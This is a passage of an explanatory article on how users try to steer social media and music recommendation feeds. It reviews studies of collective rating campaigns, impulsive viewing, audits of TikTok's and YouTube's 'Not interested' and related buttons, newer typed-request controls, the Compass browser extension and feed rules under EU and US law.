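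In an invented example, 100 readers each rate a bestseller 1 and have no interest in a niche book, while nine other readers rate the niche book 1 and have no interest in the bestseller. In a case this simple, the strength of each group's pattern, called its singular value, is the square root of the number of readers, so the bestseller's pattern has a strength of 10 and the niche book's has a strength of 3. If the system drops patterns with a strength below 4, it loses the niche book's pattern and recommends the bestseller to everyone, including the nine readers who don't want it.

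Now some of the hundred start rating the niche book 0.9, as if they liked it nearly as much as the bestseller. Five such supporters raise the strength of the weaker pattern to about 3.6, which is too little to change the recommendations. Twenty raise it to about 4.6, so the system keeps both patterns and all 109 readers get the book they like best. The supporters must keep their rating below 1, or the system would start recommending the niche book to them as well.

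Fedorova and colleagues prove a general version of this. If there are enough supporters and their ratings fall within the right range, the campaign helps the fans of the chosen item and makes nobody's recommendations worse. It doesn't necessarily help people with other minority tastes, who may still get popular items. They also give a method for calculating a suitable rating, but it requires information about everyone's preferences that a real campaign could only estimate.

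A protest against an algorithm can also benefit the company that runs it. If the platform values accurate recommendations, it now serves nine more readers correctly. If it values engagement, the total of all ratings rises from 109 to 127. However, the model leaves out the effort of the twenty supporters, who in reality would be spending time on a book that doesn't interest them.

Fedorova and colleagues also tested the idea on records from Goodreads, a site where readers list and rate books. They trained a small language model on the histories of 85,238 users to choose two young-adult books from four. It got at least one right for 98.8% of test users, but mostly because it was good at recommending popular books. They then altered the training data as if 80% of the people who read the most popular books had also added one of ten niche books to their shelves, along with an older book by one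 of the same authors. The table shows how often the model recommended five of these authors to readers who really had chosen their books, when the alternatives were by popular authors:

| Author | Readers tested | Before the campaign | After the campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| K.A. Holt | 26 | 58% | 96% |
| Allan Stratton | 21 | 10% | 100% |
| Julie Mayhew | 18 | 33% | 94% |
| Matthew Crow | 15 | 7% | 100% |
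| Edwidge Danticat | 15 | 7% | 93% |

The improvements were large, and overall accuracy hardly changed. But the groups of readers were tiny, and very few real campaigns could recruit 80% of the readers of bestsellers. The figures also cover only people who wanted the niche books, so they don't measure how often the model would have recommended those books to people who didn't want them.

Much smaller groups may be enough if they coordinate well. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, simulated fans who each add the same new song to one of their playlists. The researchers trained a model that the music service Deezer released for suggesting songs to continue a playlist, using a million playlists by American Spotify users.

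Where the fans put the song greatly affected how often it was recommended. The model learns which songs tend to follow which others. A rare song has few successors in the data, so if a fan puts the new song right after it, the model may learn that connection from a single playlist. Fans who used this method and controlled 0.025% of the playlists got the song recommended for about 0.6% of listeners' playlists, or 25 times their share. That was 40 times as many recommendations as an average song with the same number of appearances. Groups this small achieved almost nothing when they put the song in a random place.

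Larger groups did better by putting the song just before popular ones. The fans needed to know which songs were rare but didn't need access to the model. Public streaming counts were a good substitute for the full data, even though the counts came from 2024 and the playlists from 2010 to 2017. The new song displaced songs at all levels of popularity, and no single artist lost much.

The same method would work for a star with millions of fans or for one person who controls thousands of playlists. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner acknowledge both risks but found no sign in the old Spotify data that anyone was already doing this. Their result shows what coordinated listeners could achieve against one model, and the company might well respond if they tried.

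### Strategy and impulse

A person's behaviour can also differ from their preferences without any planning. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, model people with inconsistent preferences, who choose things in the moment that they don't want on reflection. Such a user can spend a long time on a platform and get very little out of it. In their model, changes to a platform can steadily increase engagement until users suddenly quit.

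Strategic behavior and inconsistent preferences are easy to confuse, because in both cases the record of what people watch misrepresents what they want. One way to tell them apart is to imagine that the feed has stopped learning. A strategic user who had been avoiding cat videos would now watch one, because it could no longer affect her feed. A student who scrolls until 2 a.m. and regrets it would probably keep scrolling, because his inconsistent preferences don't depend on what he believes about the algorithm.

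Steering a feed gets harder when a person chooses partly on impulse. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models users who decide rationally whether to start on something but impulsively how long to continue. In one example, a person wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a singer whose songs distract her. If she starts on the singer, she'll listen for a long time, and a system that maximises engagement will keep recommending the singer.

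She can steer the system by refusing the singer's songs, but she then gives up some enjoyment now for better music later. Shirali calculates how far ahead she has to look for this to be worthwhile when most other users' habits favour the singer:

Planning horizon > r(calm) / (r(calm) − r(singer))

Here r is the benefit she gets from each kind of music while working, and the horizon is roughly the number of future recommendations she takes into account. If calm music is worth 10 to her and the singer 8, she has to look more than 5 recommendations ahead, or more than 20 if the singer is worth 9.5. In effect, the system trains a user with a shorter horizon, who accepts the singer every time.

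Shirali finds that a small extra action can make this easier, even clicking a button that does nothing else for the user. The click lets her show what she wants without refusing every song by the singer. Suppose the singer is worth 8 to her, clicking reduces her payoff by 1, and she listens to calm music for half as long as she listens to the singer. The horizon she needs then falls from 5 to 3.5. This theoretical result assumes that the system interprets the click correctly, which may not be true of real controls.

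### When a platform reads behaviour as preference

Everyone in the music experiment got songs from the same random pool, yet a sentence about the algorithm nearly doubled the number of ratings. A company that saw such a jump after changing its app could easily mistake it for greater enjoyment of the music.

Cen and colleagues describe how this could mislead a platform that is testing a new algorithm. If the new algorithm makes worse recommendations, users may press "like" more often to try to fix them, and the company may then adopt it because it got more likes than the old one. Data that a company collected under one algorithm may also be a poor guide to how the same people would behave under another, since they would adapt to that one too.

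These errors can affect other users. A platform that takes the chess fans' records at face value will infer that people who like chess dislike comedy, and it may stop offering comedy to chess fans who never skipped it on purpose. In the Goodreads simulation, the system treated the supporters' actions as real interest. That happened to help readers of niche books, but the same misreading could help a group that coordinates to promote something harmful.

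*The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) models people who ignore some recommendations to keep their own views from shifting. For example, they may skip a political video because they find it interesting.

Haupt and colleagues think explicit signals are safer to take at face value because pressing a button doesn't require anyone to give up something enjoyable. Explicit signals can still be distorted for other reasons. The participant who "liked" a Blink-182 song they hated misreported their opinion of the song, though the signal correctly reflected their interest in punk. Strategic behaviour doesn't always make data worse. People who expected recommendations rated more songs, which would have given the system more to learn from if most of those ratings were sincere.

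A platform can't separate these cases from the record alone, but it could compare how people behave when they know their actions won't affect their recommendations. Haupt and colleagues asked their 100 TikTok users what they would do with a private mode that worked this way. Nearly 30 said they would watch different things. Ten would watch content they currently avoided, such as things they found embarrassing, nine would watch videos they didn't want clogging their feed, and nine would explore more. TikTok could not have learned about these interests from normal viewing, because the users were deliberately keeping them out of it.

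## How feeds respond when users try to change them

A student who presses "Not interested" on gym videos and then sees fewer of them can't be sure the button caused the change. She may also have skipped more of them that week, or people may have posted fewer. To find out what the button does, researchers need to know what her feed would have shown if she had never pressed it, and they can't learn that from her account alone.

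### Artificial accounts and donated records

In a sock-puppet audit, researchers run artificial accounts with controlled behaviour and record what the feed shows them. Two accounts can behave identically except that one presses a button. If their feeds then differ by more than chance would explain, the button is the likely cause. But these accounts lack the friends, moods and other interests of real users. An audit shows how the system responds to one pattern of behaviour, but not how many people behave that way.

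In data donation, users give researchers the activity records that a platform holds on them. The records cover months of ordinary use, including the inconsistent behaviour that a script leaves out, but they have gaps. TikTok's viewing history shows when each video started, so researchers have to infer how long someone watched it from when the next one began. Masood and colleagues received 100 usable donations, but only 66 included a list of likes, and the team could analyse the content of only about 70% of the videos in a typical history.

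The bigger problem is that users chose their own actions instead of having researchers assign them. Someone who likes a cooking video was probably already interested in cooking. Donated records can show what appeared in the feed after the like, but not what would have appeared if the user had not liked the video.

### Training a TikTok feed and then rejecting the topic

Kaplan and colleagues ran their artificial accounts in TikTok's phone app. Earlier audits had mostly used the website, which lacked many of the app's features. They chose three topics: cooking, which is common and fairly harmless; fitness, which is common but can promote unrealistic bodies; and sports betting, which is rarer and can encourage gambling. They ran the experiment five times per topic, using new accounts each time. Each run had three phases of 200 videos.

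In the first phase, an account searched for its topic and watched the first 25 results. It then went through 200 videos on the For You page, watching everything on the topic to the end and skipping the rest within two seconds. A baseline account skipped everything. This is the share of each feed that was on the topic:

| Topic | Account that watched the topic | Baseline account |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 44.5% | 8.5% |
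| Fitness | 38% | 1.5% |
| Sports betting | 44.5% | 1.5% |

The feeds adapted quickly, but even an account that watched only cooking videos got other subjects more than half the time. This fits earlier research cited in *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026), according to which TikTok typically gives 30–50% of the For You page to known interests and the rest to new material. If a student has trained her feed towards chemistry, a run of unrelated videos doesn't necessarily mean the training failed.

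For the second phase, the researchers copied each trained account's For You viewing history to several new accounts, so that accounts with the same past could behave differently. They first tried this with cooking alone, using two accounts for each kind of behaviour. Cooking made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching it, 16% for those that skipped it and 4.75% for those that pressed "Not interested". The last figure did not differ significantly from that of accounts with no history.

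The accounts that pressed "Not interested" had watched each video first, so they sent TikTok a sign of interest and then a rejection. The rejection had the greater effect. The button may therefore still work for a student who has to keep a frightening video on screen while she looks for it. Kaplan and colleagues didn't test pressing the button straight away.

Across the fifteen runs, both methods reduced the number of videos on the topic. "Not interested" left significantly fewer than skipping did in three of the five cooking runs, three of the five fitness runs and four of the five betting runs. In the other five runs, the difference was not significant.

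ChatGPT classified videos as on or off topic using their descriptions and hashtags. When the researchers compared its classifications with their own, it had missed about a fifth of the cooking videos, so the real shares of cooking videos were probably somewhat higher.

### When an account starts watching again

In the third phase, some accounts kept skipping or rejecting the topic, while others with the same history started watching it again. Kaplan and colleagues counted a relapse when an account that resumed watching got significantly more videos on the topic than its counterpart that didn't.

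| Topic | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not interested" |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

"Relapse" is a good word for this if the user is trying to give up gambling. If he gives in and watches betting videos one evening, the feed could show him more of them, even after he has consistently rejected the topic over 200 videos. But the topic returned only after the accounts started watching it again. A student who skips football videos during her exams and goes back to them in the summer would want this response. TikTok cannot tell from watch time which of the two users it is serving.

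Relapses were less common after "Not interested", perhaps because the button had a more lasting effect. It may also have given accounts fewer chances to show renewed interest, for example if they saw only a handful of betting videos in 200. The researchers limited each phase to 200 videos because too much rejection might have left nothing to watch in the third phase. With five runs per topic, the difference between betting and fitness could also be partly chance.

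### What follows a like or a share

Many TikTok users believe that liking a video brings similar ones almost immediately. Masood and colleagues tested this on TikTok histories they collected from donors between late 2023 and autumn 2024. Sixty per cent of the donors were aged 18 to 24 and nearly all the rest were 25 to 34.

The researchers used an AI model to turn the pictures and sound of each video into a list of numbers, so that they could measure how far apart any two videos were. In one example, two gaming videos are 28 units apart, and each is more than 57 units from a video of a musical event. They also used these numbers to sort the videos into 100 groups. To check the groups, they showed 22 people on a university campus two pairs of videos, one from the same group and one from different groups. People picked the pair from the same group as more similar 85% of the time.

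The researchers then compared the videos that came before and after about 83,000 likes and 40,000 shares. If the belief were right, the later videos should have been closer to the one the user had reacted to. The earlier ones were closer:

| Videos compared on each side | How much closer the earlier videos were: likes | Shares |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.60 | 5.34 |
| 50 | 0.78 | 1.07 |
| 100 | 0.35 | 0.54 |

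Masood and colleagues suggest that a run of similar videos may put people in the mood to like one, or that TikTok may respond to a like by showing something different. If the first explanation is right, the feed would have drifted away from the subject anyway, because runs of similar videos end, and it might have drifted faster without the like. The comparison is therefore strong evidence that a like doesn't fill the next few places in the feed with similar videos, but it can't show that likes have no effect.

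The comparisons also cover only a short time. The donors saw about 332 videos on an average day, so the widest comparison includes less than a third of a day's viewing on each side. Likes could still add up over weeks, or they may matter less than users think. Kaplan and colleagues cite an audit of TikTok's website by Boeker and Urman (2022), which found that following accounts and watch time influenced the feed most.

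Rapid turnover in what people watch also helps to explain why the belief survives. On any one day, the donors spent about half their viewing time on five of the 100 groups, but about four of those five were different the next day. Part of that turnover comes from the donors' own choices. Still, with subjects changing this quickly, a student who tries to change her feed will often see a change by the next day, whether or not she caused it.

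The study gives more support to the belief that a feed gets more personal over time. Videos in the donors' feeds had fewer likes on average as the months passed, which Masood and colleagues interpret as a move from popular videos to more specialised ones.

The order of videos matters too. Thirty-four people recruited online each browsed their own TikTok For You page for two ten-minute sessions. In one session, the researchers' software secretly hid a random 30% of the recommended videos. People rated that session 4.79 out of 7 for engagement, compared with 5.26 for the unaltered one. Hiding 5% made no clear difference to another 21 people. The remaining videos should have been just as good on average, so the researchers conclude that TikTok plans the sequence and that hiding some videos disrupted it. They suspect TikTok spaces out similar videos, which would fit its statement that it replaces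 some consecutive videos that are too alike. If so, checking only the very next video is a poor way to detect the effect of a like.

### How many skips undo one view

Donated records can also show how a feed's response differs between topics. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *TikTok's mental health 'rabbit hole'?* (2025) reprints a Washington Post analysis of 14.8 million videos in the viewing histories of nearly 900 US users. The Post used keywords to sort the videos by topic. It then compared the number of videos on the same topic in the 50 before and the 50 after a given video, separately for videos that users skipped and videos they watched at least 90% of.

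On average, it took 1.3 skips to undo the effect of watching one video about cats or politics, and 2.2 skips for one about mental health. If the number of skips grows in proportion to the number of videos watched, someone who watches ten videos about anxiety in an evening will need to skip 22 more to get back to where they started, and will see the beginning of each one.

Ace Bannon, a 19-year-old in Utah, started watching videos about autism because several of his friends were autistic. His feed showed him more and more of them, then filled with adults describing childhood trauma, and he wanted his old feed back. The analysis also found that watching clips about romantic relationships made mental health videos more likely to appear, so users may keep bringing those videos back without ever choosing one.

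A TikTok spokesperson called the method incomplete and said it did not reflect how the system works. The Post could not control what its donors did. Someone who finished a video about ADHD may also have searched for the condition or followed the person who made the video, so some of the apparent effect of one view could come from those other actions. Laura Edelson, a computer scientist who worked with the Post on related research, suggests that mental health may be hard to shift because people want the subject only sometimes. If a viewer watches these videos on Monday and skips them on Tuesday, the record is hard to interpret.

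### Fourteen people whose unwanted videos stayed

For *They've Over-Emphasized That One Search*, Vera and Ghosh (2025) interviewed 14 current and former TikTok users between December 2022 and February 2023. Six were aged 18 to 24 and eight were 25 to 34. The researchers asked for people who could describe videos they were actively trying to avoid, so the interviews can't show how common the problem is.

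Some participants traced the trouble to a single search. One said a friend had borrowed his phone to look up a health problem, and videos tagged #antibiotics had stayed in his feed ever since. Another said one search had shaped her feed for "the next 5 weeks". Kaplan and colleagues' accounts also began with a search, but then watched 25 of the results and every later video on the topic, so the audit doesn't show the effect of a search alone.

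Other participants blamed things they had done without meaning to. TikTok replays a video until the user swipes, so leaving a phone on a table can count as several complete views. Nearly all of them also thought that their friends' viewing affected their own feeds. One started seeing car videos after visiting her partner's page out of interest in him rather than in cars.

Nine of the 14 participants scrolled quickly past unwanted videos to get rid of them. Four watched, liked or searched for things they preferred. Two blocked accounts, but blocking removes only one creator at a time. A participant who disliked horror found that each new horror video came from a different creator. Only two used "Not interested", and both said the button was hard to find. One of them was trying to stop seeing #thatgirl videos, a genre about young women with perfect routines who get up at 5 a.m., and eventually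 deleted their account.

Vera and Ghosh call this experience algorithmic persistence, in which users see a feed keep recommending unwanted content despite their efforts to remove it. They acknowledge that 14 interviews can't establish that feeds really behave this way, and suggest testing it with a sock-puppet audit. Kaplan and colleagues' audit comes close to that test. Its accounts reduced a topic by skipping videos and usually reduced it more with "Not interested", so most of the 14 interviewees may have been relying on the weaker method. That can't explain the interviewee who pressed the button and still gave up, although one person pressing it on some videos sends a much weaker signal than a script pressing it on all of them.

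### Two studies of YouTube's buttons

The same disagreement between users and artificial accounts had already appeared on YouTube. *Meager and inadequate* describes a large field experiment that the software organisation Mozilla ran there from December 2021 to June 2022. Volunteers installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to videos. The extension randomly assigned each volunteer a version of the button, which could send YouTube a dislike, "Not interested" or "Don't recommend channel", remove the video from the viewing history, or do nothing. Random assignment let Mozilla compare the groups fairly while people used YouTube as they normally would.

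Research assistants and a computer model then judged whether later recommendations were too similar to a video the volunteer had rejected. A year later, Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, published a sock-puppet audit of the same controls, with data from August 2022. Each of their accounts watched 40 videos on one of four political or anti-religious topics, for up to 30 minutes each, and then repeated one method of removing the topic 40 times. Mozilla's *Does this button work?* gives the results in the middle column:

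| Control | Similar recommendations prevented (Mozilla) | Fall in the topic's share of the homepage (Liu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% | 49% |
| Remove from viewing history | 29% | 77% |
| Dislike | 12% | 45% |
| Not interested | 11% | 88% |

The two studies had roughly similar results for "Don't recommend channel" but opposite results for "Not interested", which was the least effective control in one and the most effective in the other.

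Repetition probably accounts for much of this. In Mozilla's *Quantitative study*, 6,147 of the 22,722 volunteers rejected a total of 30,314 videos, or about five each over up to seven months. Liu and colleagues' accounts pressed "Not interested" up to 40 times in a row on the same topic. If each press is a small piece of evidence about what someone dislikes, five scattered ones won't achieve much. "Don't recommend channel" depends less on repetition because a single press identifies exactly what to remove. Even so, in Mozilla's data about 0.1% of later recommendations still came from the rejected channel, compared with 0.4% when the button did nothing.

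The studies' figures also cover different parts of YouTube. Liu and colleagues' 88% applies to the homepage. None of their methods significantly reduced recommendations on the topic in the list beside a video, where YouTube can also use what the user is watching. Mozilla counted recommendations in both places and also found that the controls worked slightly less well beside a video.

Mozilla's volunteers also kept using YouTube afterwards. They may have watched videos similar to the ones they had rejected, which Liu and colleagues' accounts never did. Mozilla's standard was stricter too. It counted every later recommendation that resembled a rejected video as a failure, while acknowledging that one press shouldn't necessarily suppress a whole subject for good.

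Neither set of percentages is very precise. Liu and colleagues ran five accounts per method on each topic and collected ten homepage recommendations from each account at every stage, so a fall from 42% to 2% is a drop from 21 videos to one. Mozilla's percentages come from pairs of videos that research assistants checked, and the researchers had selected many of those pairs with the help of the model's predictions. YouTube may also have changed its controls since 2022.

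### Why a control can work and still disappoint

Mozilla's *‘Nothing changed’* reports a survey of 2,757 Mozilla volunteers. Of those who had used YouTube's controls, 39.3% felt that their recommendations hadn't changed, 27.6% felt that they had and 23.0% gave mixed answers. Mozilla didn't ask about age, and the volunteers had installed software to report bad recommendations, so they were more likely than most people to be unhappy with them. But one of the mixed answers shows how a real effect can feel like a failure. A user who had been rejecting music theory videos said they had once filled half the homepage and now filled perhaps a sixth, but the user was still having to reject them.

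Data from TikTok support the same conclusion. Suppose someone sees 332 videos a day, the average among Masood and colleagues' donors, and their feed shows cooking videos at the rates Kaplan and colleagues measured. They would see about 101 cooking videos a day if they watched every one, 53 if they skipped them, and 16 if they pressed "Not interested". A researcher would call that last result a great success, but a student recovering from an eating disorder who wants no food videos at all would still come across one in every 21 videos. Kaplan and colleagues also note that an effect can be statistically significant but smaller than users expect.

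Some of Mozilla's respondents said that the controls worked at first but that the unwanted videos later "crept" back. One user removed from their history a medical video about a grandmother who ate cookie dough for lunch every week. Three months later, similar stories of people harmed by something they ate or drank were still turning up. These cases differ from the relapses in Kaplan and colleagues' study because nobody controlled what the users watched in between. Some respondents blamed themselves for accidentally clicking on a clickbait video, while others blamed the algorithm for giving such videos too much weight.

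People are also much less consistent than the scripts that ran Kaplan and colleagues' accounts. They may lend their phone to a friend, fall asleep during a video or watch one out of alarm. For 200 videos, the accounts rejected every one that the software recognised as being on the topic, and they had no other history for those rejections to outweigh. The researchers don't claim that real users would get the same results.

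Users don't always pick the most effective control. Liu and colleagues surveyed 300 American adults and adjusted the answers to match the country's YouTube users. About 44% did not know "Not interested" existed. People who had used the controls rated "Don't recommend channel" more effective than "Not interested" (4.1 versus 3.4 out of 5), the reverse of what the audit found. They may have been judging by what they could see. A rejected channel usually disappears, which is easier to notice than a topic shrinking from ten videos to three.

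Real users, though, usually have something they would rather watch when they tire of a topic such as gym videos. Kaplan and colleagues' accounts rejected a topic without showing interest in anything else, so TikTok had nothing to put in its place. Liu and colleagues tested the effect of watching something else by having some accounts watch neutral news without pressing any button. The unwanted topic's share of the homepage fell by 38% on average, but the fall was significant for only two of the four topics. The Irish girl who listed her interests, or anyone else with a new hobby, would probably reject one topic and watch another, but neither audit tested that combination.

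## The controls that platforms offer

When a user presses "Not interested", the system records that she rejected one post and has to infer what else she doesn't want to see. Until now, users have mostly steered their feeds through indirect signals like this. Some newer controls reduce the need for inference by letting people name a subject or type what they want in a sentence.

| Platform | Control | What users can do |
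|---|---|---|
| Instagram | Recommendations reset (November 2024) | Clear their recommendations and start again |
| Instagram | Your Algorithm (still reaching all users in June 2026) | See, add and remove the topics linked to them |
| TikTok | Manage Topics | Ask for more or less of a broad subject |
| TikTok | Keyword filters | Filter out videos by word |
| Threads | Dear Algo (February 2026) | Address a request to the algorithm in a public post |
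| Threads | Your Algo (16 June 2026) | Make requests with a newer tool that builds on Dear Algo |
| Facebook | Plain-language Your Algorithm (13 October 2026) | Add or remove topics, or type a request |

A reset is the least selective of these controls. It makes the feed start learning again from whatever the user does next, although Trattner points out that users can keep all the accounts they follow. A student who resets her feed only to get rid of gym videos would also lose the chemistry videos she had trained it to show her, and the gym videos could return if she watched a few.

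Instagram's Your Algorithm is more selective. It shows users the topics the system has linked to them based on their past activity, so they can correct a wrong guess without losing the rest. *Instagram tests more algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Instagram was testing ways to make the panel easier to reach, such as pulling down the home screen or putting the control between videos. Adam Mosseri, who runs Instagram, said of these ideas that "some might not work".

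TikTok states that its topic controls don't remove a subject entirely. Keyword filters are stricter but depend on wording. A filter on "gym" could miss a workout video captioned "leg day" and hide a news report about a fire at a gym.

Typed requests can express distinctions that a menu leaves out, such as wanting running videos but not bodybuilding. Ammon News' *Social media's next evolution* gives the dates for the two tools on Threads, Meta's text-based network. Facebook's version came later and uses a chatbot prompt, with a large language model to interpret what people write. Hutchinson's (2026) *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* reports that Facebook also began asking some users follow-up questions after they press "Interested" or "Not interested". The answers could show what a user disliked about a post, which the "Not interested" button never recorded. Facebook says recommendations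 change in real time. If so, users could tell much more easily whether an instruction had registered.

The YouTube controls that Mozilla tested in 2021 and 2022 let viewers reject examples of a subject but not name the subject. People use Spotify's private listening mode to stop certain plays from counting toward their recommendations, rather than to ask for anything.

### Nine kinds of control on five platforms

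Cameron Moy, a doctoral student at the University of Pennsylvania, compared the controls on the five platforms most popular with American teenagers: YouTube, TikTok, Instagram, Snapchat and Facebook. He wrote up the comparison for the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US digital rights organisation. *“Levers of Control” Teenagers Can Exercise Over Their Feeds on Social Media*, from the Annenberg School for Communication, summarises his findings.

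Moy identified nine common types of control, each available only on certain platforms. Most platforms let users intervene directly in personalisation, but the options "vary widely" and he considered them quite limited. A student who has learned to manage topics on one app may therefore not find the same setting on another.

Moy also found that little is understood about how platforms label content or how the tools change feeds. The labels matter because a topic control can only act on videos the platform has assigned to that topic. Suppose a student recovering from an eating disorder removes "food". If the platform labels calorie-counting videos as "fitness", she will keep seeing them and will probably conclude that the control is broken. Moy's comparison covers which controls the platforms offer, so it can't show how well they work. That would take experiments like the ones on "Not interested".

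### When behaviour contradicts an instruction

Suppose a student types "fewer gym videos" on Monday, and by Friday she has watched several gym clips to the end because friends sent them to her. Her instruction now conflicts with her more recent behaviour. Whether the system then shows her fewer gym videos depends on how the platform has built the instruction into the ranking.

One option is to treat the instruction as another signal in the score. In this invented example, a feed shows only videos that score above 1.0, and the instruction subtracts 0.5 from every gym video:

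| | Score from predicted responses | Score after the instruction | Does the video appear? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1.2 | 0.7 | No |
| Friday | 1.6 | 1.1 | Yes |

The feed still takes her instruction into account on Friday, but her behaviour has outweighed it, and the platform hasn't told her. A platform can instead treat the instruction as a filter and remove gym videos whatever their score. X does both. Its muted words work as filters, while "Not interested" only adjusts predictions, which later behaviour can change again. Facebook's typed instructions sound closer to adjustments than filters, since Meta combines them with its existing signals.

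Letting what users watch override what they asked for would suit the student who goes back to football after her exams, and it would also correct requests that the system had misread. But it would fail the user who is trying to give up betting, because he asks not to see betting videos knowing that he will probably watch them if they appear.

Trattner argues that platforms should distinguish between reducing a topic, pausing it for a month and excluding it until further notice, which current controls tend to blur. He would let "show less" remain adaptive, provided users know it is. An explicit pause or removal should last for its stated time unless the user deliberately changes it, and reading one related article shouldn't end it. Users should also be able to suspend one inferred interest without losing the others, and to find out what will replace it in the feed.

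This handles the exam case well, since the student could pause football until July. It helps less with deciding what counts as football. Trattner accepts that topics overlap and that systems will misclassify some content, so he wants the platform to explain how it interpreted a request and let the user correct it. He also distinguishes a subject from a source and a style of coverage. Someone may want fewer disaster videos but still want to read about a disaster in the local newspaper, or find it by searching.

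Researchers could test whether a platform keeps such a promise, because its stated duration sets a clear standard. If Kaplan and colleagues had requested a binding exclusion for the accounts in their TikTok audit, any return of the excluded content would have counted as a failure.

### Compass, a system that keeps acting on the instruction

*Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes an attempt to solve the problem from outside the platform. The system is a browser extension for Shorts, YouTube's short-video feed, and it keeps acting on an instruction after the user has stopped thinking about it.

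In Compass, a user enters a title, such as "scientific fun facts", and chooses "See More" or "Avoid". A language model expands the title into a short list of the kinds of video it covers. YouTube loads several videos ahead of time, so Compass can examine each one before it appears. A model writes a description of the video from its title, tags, other details and three still images. Compass then converts the description and the user's preference into lists of numbers and measures how similar they are. If the match is uncertain, Compass asks the user whether the video fits and uses the answer to refine the preference.

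Compass checks whether at least 6% of the videos from the past 48 hours match each "See More" preference. When too few do, it searches for suitable videos, then watches and likes them in a background tab so that YouTube infers an interest. If YouTube is slow to respond, Compass inserts matching videos directly into the feed. It deletes "Avoid" videos in the browser before the user sees them.

Like a strategic user who never gets tired, Compass generates artificial behaviour to pull the feed back when the user's real behaviour moves it away from what she asked for.

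Barua and colleagues tested this on 15 people from a university population, recruited through personal connections and word of mouth. They mainly sought people aged 18 to 24. Eight used Compass, and seven used a simpler version with a settings page. The simpler version also deleted "Avoid" videos, but it promoted a "See More" subject only once, when the user created the preference, and users had to press a button to promote it again. Participants could complete up to five half-hour sessions over ten days and agreed not to use YouTube on the same account between sessions.

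| Average per participant | Compass | Simpler version |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to refine a preference | 11.5 | 0.14 |
| Rounds of artificial viewing | 21.5 | 5.9 |
| Share of feed matching "See More" preferences | 49.3% | 20.3% |
| Share of watch time on those videos | 58.7% | 21.0% |
| Ease of use, out of 100 | 84.1 | 83.2 |

The seven people with the simpler version made one refinement in total and pressed the button fewer than twice each on average. One forgot that the system existed and called it "out of sight, out of mind". The group had rated their version almost exactly as easy to use as Compass, so difficulty doesn't explain why they rarely used it. The controls were outside the feed, and nothing reminded people to go there.

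Compass users also felt more in control, and their feeds were not measurably less varied. The amount of "Avoid" content people saw did not differ significantly between the two versions, which is unsurprising because both deleted it. Some of the gap in "See More" content comes from the 107 videos that Compass inserted, about 13 per user, but Barua and colleagues attribute most of the gap to the artificial viewing.

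The researchers call the results suggestive because the study had so few participants. The test also took place on computers, although people mostly watch short videos on phones, and ten days is too short to show whether users would keep answering the prompts once the novelty wore off. Even so, the study is useful evidence on the conflict between users' instructions and their behaviour. An instruction given once affected the feed much less than one that software kept enforcing.

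### Why so few people use the controls

*Teenagers call for greater control over social media* (Conlon, 2026) reports on an Irish study in which young people wanted more control over what they see. But many of the American adults in Liu and colleagues' survey didn't know that YouTube had a "Not interested" button. Barua and colleagues cite earlier research which found that people rarely discover settings outside the feed, and that those who do set them up gradually forget to maintain them. On services that let users build their own feed, only a small fraction do.

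*Designing Usable Controls for Customizable Social Media Feeds* (Choi and Chandrasekharan, 2025) treats poor usability as a major barrier to people using feed controls, and describes Pilot, a system built to make them easier to use. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Bringing Better Feeds to Life* calls current tools "limited and underutilized" and suggests that better ones would meet existing demand. It recommends offering both small adjustments and broad ones, such as muting all weight-loss content, and presenting them at sign-up instead of burying them in the settings.

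The Compass test suggests that timing and visible results matter at least as much as ease of use. Compass users made 73 of their 92 refinements inside the feed. They also pressed YouTube's like and dislike buttons more often than the other group, apparently because a press now produced a suggested preference that they could see. Without Compass, a press has a delayed effect that the user may never notice.

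### Choices that the law has added

Since early December 2026, Instagram users aged 13 to 17 in the United States have been able to turn recommendations off (Bell, *US teens, and only teens, can now opt out*, 4 December 2026). The change follows an $18 billion settlement that Meta reached with 48 states in August (ABC News, *Meta’s new rules for kids go further, but critics say not enough*, 2026).

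On Instagram, a US teenager who opts out of algorithmic recommendations gets a Home feed, a Reels feed or both, with only posts from accounts they follow, in chronological order. Parents who supervise a teenager's account can make this the default. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Instagram implements algorithm opt-out for US teens* that users with this default can still open the feed of recommendations. Teenagers in other countries don't have the option, and most college students are too old for it.

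In the European Union, the rules apply to adults as well. Article 27 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems and how users can influence them. If a platform offers several ways to order a feed, it must also let users reach that choice directly. Article 38 requires the largest platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender system that doesn't rely on profiling, meaning the use of personal data to infer things such as a person's interests. That version need not be chronological, so a platform could, for example, show everyone what is popular.

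Neither article gives users a right to a full reset. European Commission guidelines from 2025 recommend complete and permanent resets for minors, along with feedback that has "swift, direct and lasting effects". The guidelines are voluntary, but the Commission considers them when it judges whether platforms are protecting minors as the Act requires. The Commission is still preparing the Digital Fairness Act, which might add further rights. Australia's opt-out was also only a proposal in late October, when *Australia’s proposed algorithmic opt-out gets pushback* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported that Mosseri opposed parts of it.

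Turning recommendations off settles the conflict between a student's instructions and her behaviour, because what she watches no longer affects what comes next. It also removes things she would have liked but didn't know to look for. The Knight-Georgetown Institute cites research in which chronological feeds led people to switch back to recommendations, encouraged spam and sometimes increased exposure to harmful content. Chronological order favours accounts that post most often, so one busy account can crowd out a friend who posts once a week. It also makes little sense for Spotify, because listeners rarely choose a song by how recently it came out.

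Tech Policy Press' *The Case for Mandating Finer-Grained Control Over Social Media Algorithms* criticises laws that offer only a choice between two feeds. A student who can only turn off all recommendations cannot remove gym content while keeping chemistry content.

### Who should have to do the work?

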